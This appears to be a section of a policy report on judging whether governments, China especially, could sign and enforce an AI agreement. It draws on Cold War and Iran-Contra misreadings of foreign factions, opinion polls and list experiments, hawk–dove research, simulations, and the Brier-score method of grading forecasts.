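### Seeing a plan where there was none

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the best-known explanation for such errors in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). He argued that governments see one another as more centralised, disciplined and coordinated than they are. Officials know about the quarrels, delays and misunderstandings in their own ministries, but they mostly see only the results of a foreign government's actions, and it is easy to read a plan into those results. When two foreign officials contradict each other, observers therefore suspect deception before confusion. Bessent avoided this error in 2025 when he acknowledged that China's delay in releasing minerals might be a glitch.

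The opposite error also occurs, and President John F. Kennedy and his advisers made both on 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. Soviet officers in Cuba fired a missile without Moscow's permission and shot down an American U-2 spy plane, for which the Soviet defence minister reprimanded them. Kennedy took the attack as an escalation by Moscow. That morning, a second letter had arrived from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, with tougher terms than the first. Soviet records opened in the 1990s indicate that Khrushchev toughened the terms himself because he thought he could get more, but some of Kennedy's advisers concluded that hardliners had overruled him.

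Telling analysts to expect more division would therefore have corrected one of these mistakes but made the other worse. Kennedy's advisers needed to know which decisions Khrushchev had made, and they could not find out that day.

### Stalin and his supposed hardliners

In August 1942 Winston Churchill flew to Moscow to tell Joseph Stalin that there would be no Allied landing in France that year. Stalin ended the first evening on friendly terms and was harsh the next day. Churchill told his cabinet that this was most likely because Stalin's colleagues had taken the news worse than he had, and might have more power than people in London supposed.

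Harry Truman formed a similar impression at the Potsdam conference of July 1945. According to Time, he later recalled thinking that Stalin would stand by his agreements but "had a Politburo on his hands like the 80th Congress". Truman was describing a foreign dictatorship in terms of his own opposition, the Republican Congress that had fought him at home.

The archives contain almost the opposite. *The Allies are Pressing on you to Break your Will…* (Pechatnov, 1999) published cables from Stalin's files about the foreign ministers' conference in London in September 1945, where Vyacheslav Molotov represented the Soviet Union. On the opening day, Molotov agreed that France and China could join discussions of all the peace treaties but not vote on all of them. Ten days later Stalin sent him a furious reprimand, and on 22 September Molotov astonished the other ministers by demanding that they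 reverse the decision.

Truman and the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, sent urgent messages asking Stalin to overrule Molotov, although Molotov had admitted that he was acting on Stalin's instructions. Stalin pretended to consult Molotov, then replied that he agreed with him.

Stalin took a harder line than Molotov on other matters too. When US Secretary of State James Byrnes proposed a treaty to keep Germany disarmed for 20 to 25 years, Molotov recommended supporting it if the Americans made concessions on the Balkans. Stalin saw the proposal as an attempt to give the United States a permanent role in Europe, and told Molotov to make the treaty conditional on a similar one about Japan. Pechatnov thinks Stalin meant this condition to block the proposal.

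Stalin then went on holiday to the Black Sea, and the foreign reports became stranger. In November, Truman received a report that Stalin had "probably been deposed", probably by a group under Molotov. In December, the US legation in Bern passed on a story that Stalin had run away with a young Georgian princess, leaving behind hardliners around Molotov and pro-Western doves under Marshal Georgy Zhukov. Stalin was in fact reading two or three dozen official documents a day. He had just rebuked Molotov, the supposed leader of the hardliners, for presenting himself as "more liberal than the government" after Molotov accepted an American proposal about voting on policy for occupied Japan.

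Better evidence was available at the time. Averell Harriman, the American ambassador, had visited Stalin in October. Resis, in *Stalin, the Politburo, and the Onset of the Cold War*, quotes him in December as seeing no evidence "that Stalin will not be the boss in all matters that interest him". Opposing Stalin was also more dangerous for a Politburo member than opposing Truman was for a member of the US Congress. Of the 33 men who joined the Politburo as full or candidate members between 1919 and 1938, Resis counts fifteen who were executed or died in prison, two who killed themselves and two who were assassinated.

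The Politburo did contain disagreements. In February 1946 two members published sharply different views on a vital policy question in the same issue of the newspaper Pravda, and Resis thinks the dispute was genuine. Historians still argue about how many Soviet policies began with Stalin's subordinates. But even colleagues who disagree, or who supply most of the ideas, may be unable to stop the leader from making or breaking a promise.

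How much harm the misreading did is hard to establish. The appeals of September 1945 gained nothing, and Molotov thought Truman's message showed "a bit of panic". They probably did limited harm, because Stalin was the right man to approach, even if the reason for approaching him was wrong. Byrnes met him in Moscow that December and reached several agreements. The greater danger was in believing that concessions would strengthen Stalin against hardliners, because he was more hardline than any of them.

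Soviet leaders misread the Allies too. During the London conference, Molotov told Stalin that the Americans must have agreed their position with the British in advance, and that the French and Chinese had followed. The four delegations often did side against him. But at one point Byrnes was ready to compromise, and John Foster Dulles, a Republican in his own delegation, opposed the compromise. A Soviet analyst who knew how treaties pass the US Senate might have asked what terms Dulles could accept. Stalin instead told Molotov not to grieve if the conference failed, because the failure would be Byrnes's.

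### The "moderates" in Tehran

In 1985 the United States secretly broke its own embargo on arms sales to Iran and its policy of not paying for hostages. The Tower Commission (1987), which President Ronald Reagan appointed to investigate, identified two motives. Officials were anxious to free seven Americans whom kidnappers had seized in Beirut. Some officials also wanted contacts in Tehran before the death of Ayatollah Khomeini set off a struggle over the succession.

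In July 1985 David Kimche, a senior Israeli diplomat, told Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, that some Iranian officials wanted a political conversation with the United States. The intermediary was an Iranian arms dealer, Manucher Ghorbanifar. The CIA had given up trying to recruit him in 1980 because it considered him unreliable and untrustworthy. In November 1984 he had suggested that the Americans pay cash for the hostages, with himself as middleman. McFarlane apparently knew none of this when he met Kimche, or even that Ghorbanifar was the intermediary.

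Ghorbanifar, Israel and Iran each had a reason to tell the Americans that moderates existed. Ghorbanifar stood to earn money from any deal. Israel wanted to sell arms, strengthen Iran against Iraq and, in the commission's view, draw the United States away from the Arab states. Iran badly needed American-made missiles to counter Iraq's tanks and aircraft. An Iranian official who cared nothing for better relations would have had the same reason to sound moderate as one who wanted them, so McFarlane could not tell the two apart by how moderate they sounded.

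Between August 1985 and October 1986 Iran received about 2,000 anti-tank missiles, as well as parts for anti-aircraft missiles. McFarlane flew to Tehran in May 1986 but met none of the country's top leaders and left without the hostages. The congressional report *Iran-Contra Affair* (1987) covers the visit in a chapter called "Deadlock in Tehran". The kidnappers released three Americans during the affair, but gunmen in Beirut took three more in the autumn of 1986.

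One participant had by then abandoned the theory. In July 1986 Amiram Nir, an Israeli official helping to run the operation, briefed Vice President George H. W. Bush in Jerusalem. According to notes by Bush's aide, Nir said they were dealing with the most radical elements in Iran, because the radicals could deliver and the moderates could not. The Americans had looked for Iranians who wanted an agreement and assumed that these people could also carry one out.

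Iran's leadership was divided, but the labels described the divisions poorly. Late in the affair, an Iranian contact told the Americans that Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, the speaker of parliament, had brought all the main groups into the dealings so that each would share responsibility. People close to a rival cleric, Hussein-Ali Montazeri, then leaked the story to a Lebanese magazine, which published it in November 1986. Reagan had to explain to Arab allies, Congress and the American public why he had armed a government he was urging others to isolate.

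It is disputed how far this was a misreading. Reagan insisted that he had been trying to win over moderate politicians, but the commission concluded that the real purpose was to free the hostages (Los Angeles Times, 1987). If the commission was right, the talk of "moderates" may have been less an assessment than a respectable reason for something Reagan already wanted to do. The record cannot settle the question. *Declassification of Report* (Raul, 1987) summarised for the White House a draft report which said that Reagan had made the August 1985 decision so casually that nobody wrote it down.

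The commission also worried about the intelligence analysts. In May 1985 they had updated a formal estimate on Iran for the National Security Council (NSC) staff, some of whom wanted a new policy. The update hinted that allies might supply Iran with arms. Graham Fuller, the CIA official in charge of the estimate, denied in *Tower Commission Recommendation Page V-6* (1987) that the NSC staff had influenced it. He said the staff had asked the questions but had no part in writing the answers, and had even asked the analysts to point out where their information was weak.

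That is a good defence of the procedure. But Fuller acknowledged sharing some of the staff's concerns, and less than two weeks before the estimate he had sent his own memo on Iran to the CIA's director and several policy officials. The staff had no need to pressure him where he already agreed with them. The estimate would have been a better check on the policy if it had also required review by someone who doubted that Iran had useful moderates.

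### A weapons programme nobody would admit to

The R Street Institute cites the Soviet biological weapons programme as proof that governments cheat. In the same case, foreigners could not tell whether a leader was lying, ignorant or unable to control his own armed forces.

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Leningrad institute, defected to Britain and described secret work on plague and other diseases. The following May, the American and British ambassadors confronted Anatoly Chernyaev, an aide to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. According to David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), Chernyaev thought that the ambassadors might be mistaken, that Gorbachev might know about the programme and not have told him, or that Gorbachev might not know either.

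The last two possibilities called for different responses. If Gorbachev was hiding the programme, the way to end it was to make hiding it damaging for him. If his generals were hiding it from him, he might be grateful for the evidence, and a public accusation could weaken him against them. American and British leaders raised the matter privately and said little in public. They had other reasons to protect Gorbachev that year, since they needed his consent to German unification.

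Part of the answer has since come from papers that a Soviet official, Vitaly Katayev, kept at home. They include a memo about the programme that Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for military industry, sent to Gorbachev the day after the ambassadors' visit. Gorbachev therefore knew something about the programme no later than mid-May 1990, yet he kept denying to foreign leaders that it existed. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the programme, wrote that Gorbachev had approved a five-year plan for it in the 1980s. No such document is publicly known, and Zaikov's memo was incomplete, so Gorbachev could have known of the programme and still had a poor idea of its size.

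Boris Yeltsin admitted to Bush in early 1992 that the programme had existed and banned it by decree that April. American and British officials doubted that the military was obeying the ban. In September the three governments agreed in Moscow that inspectors could visit any non-military biological site, and that visits to military sites would follow once they had settled the rules. Inspectors visited non-military sites in all three countries in 1993 and 1994. Russia then insisted on reciprocal terms for visits to military sites. The other two governments would not accept them, and by the mid-1990s the process had stopped. Foreign inspectors have never entered Russia's three main military biological institutes.

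Yeltsin may have wanted to open the institutes but lacked the power. He depended on the army's tanks when he fought his parliament in October 1993, just as the inspections were beginning, so he had reason not to challenge the generals. Vladimir Putin later gained much firmer control over the armed forces, but the institutes stayed closed, so by then, at least, the president was unwilling to open them. The military's files remain secret, so historians cannot say when unwillingness replaced weakness as the reason, or whether both applied from the start.

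A mistaken Soviet belief about the United States also helped keep the programme going. President Richard Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, but Soviet officials assumed he was lying and that the Americans had hidden their work, as the Soviets had. Alibek toured American sites with a Soviet delegation in December 1991 and found old, disused buildings. He wrote that his superiors still wanted a report saying the United States had a weapons programme. They may have needed an American threat to justify their budget, so here too it is hard to tell whether the belief was an honest error or a convenient one.

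The drawback of avoiding public pressure was that the inspections lost momentum before they reached the most important sites. The US government still says that Russia has an offensive biological weapons programme, which Russia denies. Public pressure in 1990 might have opened the military institutes while the Soviet Union needed Western help, or it might have forced Gorbachev from office sooner.

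### When reading a division helped

In the summer of 1990 Gorbachev had to decide whether to accept a united Germany in NATO. Many of his generals and party officials opposed it, and a party congress was due to open in Moscow on 2 July. His foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told US Secretary of State James Baker that evidence that NATO was changing would help Gorbachev at home. On 6 July, while the congress was sitting, NATO leaders issued a declaration offering Moscow a new relationship and promising to rely less on nuclear weapons. Gorbachev remained party leader after the congress. On 16 July he and the German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, announced that a united Germany could stay in NATO.

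Shevardnadze was also a contact who gained from appearing moderate, so his word alone should have counted for little. But the Americans could check it, because opponents attacked Gorbachev's foreign policy in speeches at the congress and newspapers printed what they said. Even if Shevardnadze had invented the danger, NATO would have lost little by issuing the declaration, which promised changes that the end of the Cold War was already bringing. The declaration's effect is uncertain, because Gorbachev had conceded in May that Germany could choose its own alliances, and Kohl was also offering money.

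Putnam describes another success, though a shakier one. In 1977 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) demanded spending cuts from Italy in return for a loan, and the unions and left-wing parties objected. The IMF's negotiator met their leaders himself, then reworked the proposal to put more weight on long-term investment while keeping the immediate cuts. The Communists supported it at first, but their support collapsed in a quarrel between party factions, which the negotiator had not allowed for. The economist Luigi Spaventa argued that the unions and Communists had wanted the cuts all along and found it useful to blame the IMF.

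Such successes are probably more common than the literature suggests, because historians have more reason to write about a scandal or a war. Some successes, such as correct advice against signing a hopeless treaty, may also leave no event to study. Suppose governments make 100 assessments and get 70 right. If historians write up half of the 30 failures but only a tenth of the 70 successes, readers will find 15 failures and seven successes, and will think governments are wrong about two-thirds of the time when the true figure is 30%.

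Which papers survive is also a matter of luck. Stalin and Molotov usually talked in the Kremlin and wrote nothing down. Pechatnov could read their exchanges because Molotov was in London and Stalin later went to the seaside. Snyder and Diesing's study is less biased towards blunders because they selected cases that were crises, but crises often result from earlier misjudgements.

### Claims about factions in Washington and Beijing

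The cases suggest questions an analyst could ask before believing a story about a foreign faction, but they do not give a reliable error rate.

| Misreading | Example | What to ask at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Treating one act as the decision of a united government | The U-2 shot down over Cuba | Could a local commander or ministry have done this without orders? |
| Sorting officials into hawks and doves | The report on Molotov and Zhukov in 1945 | When did the supposed dove last change a decision? |
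| Relying on contacts who gain from appearing moderate | Ghorbanifar | What can they deliver before anyone pays them? |
| Assuming that others' politics work like one's own | Truman on the Politburo | When did these colleagues last defeat their leader? |

Alicia Garcia Herrero advises Beijing to court the friendlier parts of Trump's team, which resembles Snyder and Diesing's advice and assumes that such a faction exists. But Bessent gains influence if Chinese officials see him as the reasonable alternative to Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Snyder and Diesing found negotiators using this tactic, telling the other side to make a deal with them because their rivals at home were worse. Bessent may well be sincere about the chip controls, but Beijing would learn more by checking whether he has ever got one loosened.

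Claims about Beijing more often overstate its unity, as in the remark from Trump's CBS interview that in China "whatever Xi says goes". The Stalin case partly supports that remark, since foreigners who imagined a powerful opposition around a dictator were badly wrong. The Asia Society's map of ranks and commission seats does not show which officials would oppose an AI agreement. Harriman's statement that Stalin would be the boss in the matters that interested him is a safer guide to Xi than the CBS remark, because it allows for enforcement to lapse when the leader's attention moves elsewhere.

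## Evidence from surveys and experiments

A pollster can find out within a week whether people would accept limits on AI, while historians wait decades for a leadership's private papers. An experimenter can show different versions of an agreement to randomly chosen groups and see which wins more support. Both methods work best on the general public, which rarely votes on international agreements, and are hardest to use on the few people who could block one.

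### What Americans would give up

In a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

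When a poll lets respondents call every goal important, their answers don't show what they would sacrifice. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports on an April 2026 poll in which the firm Change Research made 2,702 registered voters choose between goals. A majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead in AI. Supporters of stricter rules also outnumbered opponents among Republicans. But in the firm's March 2025 poll, most voters had also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China down.

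Polls that used different wording got less clear results. In a Politico poll in September 2026, 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind (Goddard 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). The same month, CBS and YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults. Very few wanted to stop AI completely and many wanted to slow it, but most also thought the United States had to develop it faster than China (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*). Voters probably see fewer drawbacks in "stricter rules" than in "slowing down", although strict enough rules would also slow AI down.

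These poll questions were about the United States holding back while China continued. Voters who fear falling behind might still accept a limit that also binds China, but the polls did not measure how many would.

The phrase "falling behind" also assumes that people think their country is ahead. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026 and found that 36% said China was more advanced in AI, 12% said the United States was, and a third were unsure. Someone who believes China is ahead might support a mutual limit because it would stop China's lead from growing, or oppose it because it would keep America in second place. Pew also found that 54% of Republicans considered American leadership in AI extremely or very important, compared with 34% of Democrats. A treaty would need at least 11 Republican votes in the new Senate, so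 Republican opinion matters more than the national average.

### Asking about an agreement

Pollsters have asked much less about an AI agreement with China. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters online in June 2026. It found that 55% supported international coordination on standards and 26% opposed it, but the question was about coordination with allies. Majorities in both parties, including 72% of Republicans, also supported controls on AI exports to adversaries, and those controls are China's main grievance.

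Two other surveys are encouraging but vague. In June 2025 the Committee of 100, a Chinese-American civic group, found fairly broad support for more cooperation with Beijing on diplomatic issues, according to The Star's *US-China cooperation backed by most Americans, new national survey reveals* (2026). *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* describes a survey in which 2,000 American adults chose who should manage the most powerful AI systems. They preferred multinational and public-private partnerships, even though they had rated American dominance as very important. A "multinational partnership" could include only allies such as Britain and Japan, so respondents who chose it may still oppose working with China.

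CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, asked the survey question closest to a real treaty. The question was about a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, enforced by an international agency. Respondents first read arguments on both sides. Between 60% and 64% found the opposing arguments convincing, including the warning that enemies could gain the upper hand, and between 74% and 81% found the supporting arguments convincing. In the end, 74% favoured the treaty, with no significant difference between the political parties.

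People can therefore still support a treaty after hearing a warning about the enemy if they also hear the case for the treaty. In a real campaign, many would hear mostly the warning. An older survey by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, found that the threat of Chinese leadership in AI could weaken support for restrictions, although supporters of rapid development remained a minority.

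The alternative offered in a poll question can change the result just as much. The AI Policy Institute asked two versions of a question about banning local data centres, with the same wording for the ban. 57% chose the ban when the alternative was data centres with no rules on AI, but only 38% did when the alternative came with safety rules. A poll will likewise make a treaty look more popular if the alternative is an uncontrolled arms race than if it is good American rules.

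Experiments on climate agreements give a better idea of how people react to the risk of cheating. In *Mass support for global climate agreements depends on institutional design* (2013), Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve showed people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States agreements with randomly varied terms. Support was higher when more countries took part and when a country that missed its target faced a small penalty. Americans might also prefer an AI agreement with penalties, but climate agreements don't involve a single rival whose cheating could threaten national security.

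A survey experiment could directly and cheaply test whether voters care about verification. Researchers could describe the same cap on training runs to two groups of 1,000 Americans each, telling one group that inspectors would catch 90% of violations and the other that they would catch 50%. If about half of all respondents supported the cap, the difference between the groups would have a margin of error of about four percentage points. A gap of ten points would therefore be clear evidence that voters care about verification.

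### Why Chinese answers need correcting

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in several countries, is the best recent comparison of American and Chinese public opinion on AI regulation. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation to international regulation, and Americans had no clear preference. Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international regulation. The Chinese and American results may still be compatible with an agreement, because national regulators in both countries would enforce it.

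Chinese people also seem less worried about AI than Americans. In a University College London survey, under 10% of Chinese respondents worried that AI would reduce job openings (South China Morning Post, *Less than 10% of Chinese public worried about AI destroying jobs*). In 2023 the Center for Long-Term AI, a Beijing research organisation, asked Chinese respondents about the open letter proposing a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. About 27% supported such a pause and another 6% wanted a broader one. In an American survey that year with different wording, 51% supported a pause (Jamestown Foundation).

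The closest evidence from China on a deal with Washington concerns trade. China Focus' *Chinese Public Expects to be Treated as Equals in Trade* reports that people expected either a balanced agreement or one in which the United States had to make concessions. If they expect the same for AI, a cap that left American companies with more computing power would be hard to defend in China.

All these answers come from people who may be afraid to criticise official policy. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) attributes the quiet debate to "control, not consent". Such control may lead people to hide their worries from the interviewer, or they may have none because censors have removed the news that would have caused them.

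Researchers can partly correct for hidden opinions with a *list experiment*, in which people report how many statements they agree with, but not which ones. Suppose China's government has accepted a cap on training runs, and 85% of people say they support it when asked directly. Researchers then randomly split 2,000 other people into two equal groups.

| Group | What the list contains | Average number of statements accepted |
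|---|---|---|
| A | Three harmless statements, such as "I usually pay by phone" | 1.7 |
| B | The same three, plus "The government was right to accept the cap" | 2.3 |

Random assignment should make the groups alike except for the list they saw, so the extra 0.6 comes from the fourth statement. This means about 60% of people agree with that statement, and the direct question overstated support by 25 points.

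A person in group B who answers "two" doesn't reveal their view of the cap, but one who answers "four" does, so researchers choose harmless statements that few people would all accept. The main drawback is lower precision. If the answers in each group have a standard deviation of 0.9, the estimate of 60% has a margin of error of about eight points, compared with less than two for a direct question to 2,000 people. Some people also count carelessly when a list gets longer, and their errors can look like concealed dissent.

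Published estimates of concealed dissent in China are large. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick found in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024) that more than 90% of respondents supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but only 50% to 70% did in list experiments. They consider even the lower figures an upper limit, because some people may not trust the list format either. Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg earlier found a gap of about 25 percentage points between the two methods on four questions about support for the regime.

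Neither study was about AI, so subtracting 25 points from every Chinese AI poll would be a mistake. Admitting that you fear for your job is probably less risky than criticising the party. The direction of the error also depends on official policy. While the government promotes AI, people may hide a wish for limits. If Xi accepted a cap, they might instead hide their opposition to it, and polls would make the agreement look more secure than it was.

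A list experiment also can't reveal an opinion that censorship kept someone from forming. Even a perfect measure of Chinese public opinion wouldn't show whether the party leadership would approve an agreement. It would mostly help an analyst judge claims that the public would be outraged.

### Hawks, doves and the price of approval

Americans often say that only Richard Nixon could have gone to China, because his anti-communist record protected him from accusations of weakness. Hawks favour pressure and confrontation with rivals, while doves favour compromise. Voters know less than a president about a rival's intentions, so they have to consider why the president is recommending a deal.

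Suppose that half of 100 possible deals are good for the country. A dove would propose all 50 good ones and 40 of the bad ones, so a voter who hears him recommend a deal should give it a 56% chance of being good. A hawk would propose 40 of the good ones and 10 of the bad ones, so a deal he recommends has an 80% chance of being good. But he would pass up 10 good deals that the dove would have proposed.

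Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks tested the idea on Americans in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (2019). Respondents read about an imaginary president, randomly described as a hawk or a dove, and about that president's policy towards a rival. Conciliation won more approval when a hawk pursued it. Respondents were more confident that the policy was wise, and they were more likely to see the hawk as a moderate. The hawk's advantage held whether the policy succeeded or failed.

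Hawkish leaders in the real world may make peace only when it is easy, which would make them look more persuasive than they are. The experiment rules this out through randomisation, but its respondents did not hear senators or television advertisements claim that the president had been fooled.

In *The Ratification Premium*, Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018) study how presidents win Senate support for arms control treaties, using a formal model and comparisons between pairs of treaties from the Cold War and after it. They agree that a dovish president has a credibility problem when he proposes arms reductions, but argue that he can solve it by winning the endorsement of well-informed legislators. In return, those legislators usually want more defence effort in areas the treaty doesn't cover. A dove will therefore not necessarily fail more often than a hawk, but he will have to concede more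 for the same support.

The treaties of 2002 and 2010 with Russia illustrate the difference. The Senate approved George W. Bush's treaty by 95 votes to none. It approved Barack Obama's New START by 71 to 26, after his administration had promised about $85 billion over ten years for the nuclear weapons complex. Obama may have had to promise so much partly because New START was long and detailed, while Bush's treaty was only a few pages long. Hawks also make concessions. In 1972 Nixon's own defence secretary made his support for the first US-Soviet limits on missiles conditional on money for new submarines and bombers.

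Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, argues that hawks don't have the same advantage when leaders don't face elections. A dictator has little need to convince the public, and the senior officials who can remove him often know as much about foreign affairs as he does, so a reputation for toughness would not persuade them. A dovish dictator is also more eager to negotiate than a hawkish one. Goldfien therefore expects hawks to be best placed to make peace in democracies, and doves in autocracies.

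He tests this on Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in the 1980s, and on Menachem Begin of Israel and Anwar Sadat of Egypt in the 1970s. He finds that in both cases the elected hawk could win support at home and the unelected dove was free to make bold offers. But both cases have the same combination of leaders and ended in peace, so they can't show that other combinations fail. Nixon's opening to China succeeded even though Mao Zedong is hard to describe as a dove. Sadat's freedom also had a limit. Soldiers hostile to his peace with Israel were among those who assassinated him in 1981, though Egypt kept the treaty.

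All three studies accept that hawks are more credible than doves when they recommend cooperation to a democratic public. Mattes and Weeks measured the effect on voters, Kreps and colleagues worked out how doves can compensate for it, and Goldfien limited the claim to leaders who face elections. The studies differ mainly on how much the advantage matters, because a dove who can offer enough in return for support may still get a treaty approved.

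If the findings apply to AI, Trump's support would help an agreement with China more than the same support from a president known for favouring compromise, but he may also be less interested in reaching one. A more dovish successor might want the agreement but have to offer senators more money for military AI or tighter chip controls in return for their support. The money could speed up the competition the agreement was supposed to slow, and the controls could make China refuse to sign.

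Chinese officials could make good use of this evidence, since Trump's public record makes it fairly easy to classify him as a hawk or a dove. US officials would have more trouble applying Goldfien's theory to Xi, because they would first have to decide which he is on AI. Foreigners made such judgements about Stalin confidently and were mostly wrong.

### Reaching the people who could block a deal

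Results from experiments on ordinary citizens may still apply to politicians. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), Joshua Kertzer compared 162 pairs of results from experiments on both groups and found that political scientists had exaggerated the differences in how they made decisions. If he is right, senators may react to a hawkish president's endorsement much as voters do. But senators and voters who react similarly to new information can still hold different opinions, and senators also have donors and party leaders to consider.

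Serving politicians have occasionally taken part in experiments. Michael Tomz, Jessica Weeks and Keren Yarhi-Milo gave members of Israel's parliament an imaginary crisis and randomly varied what they were told about public opinion. The members were more willing to use force when the public favoured it, and thought that defying the public would do serious political damage. This is good evidence that opinion can influence the people who approve policy. However, voters may have less influence over treaties than over wars. The Senate rejected the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999 although about four in five Americans supported it.

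There is no publicly known comparable experiment on US senators or Chinese officials about an AI agreement. A survey of students at elite Chinese universities, published by the Jamestown Foundation, found less support for pausing AI than surveys of American adults had. The students' answers are poor evidence of what the people now running Chinese ministries think, though some of the students may eventually hold those jobs.

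Simulated negotiations can include former officials and other experts. The best-documented series on AI is Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which teams act as governments and AI companies while the technology advances. Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues reviewed 43 games in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). International agreements and challenges to their robustness both came up repeatedly. The review relies on what the facilitators observed, so it can suggest how an agreement might break down but not how likely that is. A Western player in the role of China's leader also acts on Western assumptions about what China would do, which may themselves need testing.

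Replacing the players with language models would be cheaper, but the models may not make the same choices. *Human vs. Machine* (Max Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared models with more than 100 national-security experts in a fictional US-China crisis. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts' but differed significantly on individual actions. An assessor therefore could not rely on the models to predict whether a particular committee chairman would block a treaty.

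A more useful simulation would have former Senate staff and company executives vote on an agreement after the negotiators had signed it, with former Chinese officials playing China. Organisers could run it many times, sometimes with inspections and sometimes without. The Chinese players might still repeat their government's position in front of foreigners, and each game would have too few of them for a list experiment to reveal what they really thought.

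## Evidence from forecasts: scoring assessments against outcomes

An analyst who has studied the votes, the agencies and the polls still has to judge how likely the foreign government is to keep its promise. She can test her judgements only by recording them as predictions and comparing them with what happens. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) reports that intelligence organisations seldom keep such a record, partly because few analysts attach numbers to their predictions.

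The assessment that a government "cannot deliver" is hard to check because it sets no deadline and does not define delivering. If the government approves an agreement, the analyst can say she meant enforcement. If it enforces the agreement for a year, she can say enforcement will eventually collapse. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues describe this defence in *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), along with the claim that the predicted event almost happened. They add that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 10% or as high as 90%. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff thought a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs had about a 30% chance of success, but their written advice to President Kennedy said only that it had "a fair chance". He took this as encouragement, and the landing failed within three days.

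### Three predictions instead of one

Suppose an analyst in Washington is assessing a proposed agreement with China that would require companies to report training runs above a certain size. She can split her judgement into steps and decide beforehand what would show whether she was right about each one.

| Step | Her probability | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | 50% | Both governments publish the same signed text by the end of 2027 |
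| Approval, given signature | 60% | Within a year of signature, China publishes a binding rule that makes companies report such runs |
| Enforcement for two years, given approval | 70% | A panel chosen in advance finds no unreported run that the Chinese authorities left unpunished for more than 90 days |

The chance that the agreement is signed, approved and enforced is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 21%. Much of the doubt is about whether the two sides will sign at all, so this figure doesn't show that China cannot deliver. Once they have signed, the chance of approval and enforcement is 42%. If the United States held its companies back only after China had approved the agreement, the relevant figure would be the 70% chance of enforcement. By the arithmetic in the first section, a 42% chance justifies signing only if the loss from being cheated would be less than about three-quarters of the gain from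 a working agreement. At 70%, the loss could be more than twice the gain.

The rules for settling a prediction also have to cover awkward cases. Here, an oral understanding like the one in Shenzhen would not count as a signature, and if China kept the panel out, the third prediction would stay unresolved instead of counting as a success. Even simple predictions need such rules. If an analyst had predicted in September 2026 that the two governments would hold their next AI exchange by the end of November, someone scoring her prediction would now have to decide whether the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen was an exchange.

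Splitting the judgement into separate predictions also prevents undeserved credit. If the talks collapse over Taiwan, a single forecast of 21% looks good, although nobody has learned anything about China's ability to enforce the rule. By the analyst's estimates, only 30 of 100 such proposals would get far enough to test her third prediction.

### How the scoring works

The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose one analyst gives an 80% chance that China will approve the agreement on time, and another gives 30%. If China does not approve it on time, the first scores 0.8², or 0.64, and the second scores 0.3², or 0.09. If it does, they score 0.04 and 0.49.

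An analyst gets the lowest score on average by reporting the probability she believes. If she thinks the chance is 30%, she should expect a score of 0.21 if she says so and 0.25 if she says 10% to sound decisive.

A single result proves little, since someone who says 80% expects to be wrong one time in five. Over many predictions, an assessor can check her *calibration*, which is good if about 70% of the events she rated at 70% happen, and likewise for other probabilities.

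Calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. Suppose governments approve 70 of 100 signed agreements. A forecaster who gives every agreement a 70% chance, which is the base rate, is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell anyone which ones will fail. Another forecaster gives 60 of the agreements a 90% chance, and 54 of them pass. She gives the other 40 a 40% chance, and 16 pass. She is perfectly calibrated too, but her average Brier score is 0.15 and his is 0.21. The difference comes from *discrimination*, the ability to separate events that will happen from events that won't:

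average Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration

Uncertainty depends only on the base rate, so it is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21, for both forecasters. Her discrimination score is 0.06 and his is zero.

The base rate is the best starting point, provided the analyst accounts for governments' tendency to sign agreements they expect to be ratified. She can then adjust the estimate for facts specific to the case, such as a committee chairman who refuses to hold hearings.

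### How well people have done

Psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the first large test of political forecasting. As Collins recounts in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock asked 284 experts over almost 20 years to rate three possible outcomes of each event, such as a government losing ground, keeping its position or strengthening it. The experts made about 29,000 predictions. They were overconfident and had difficulty beating even simple statistical models.

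Many readers concluded that experts do no better than guessing. Tetlock and colleagues caution that the study was not designed to bring out the experts' best work. It had no public winners or losers, and Tetlock had to promise wary professionals anonymity before they would take part.

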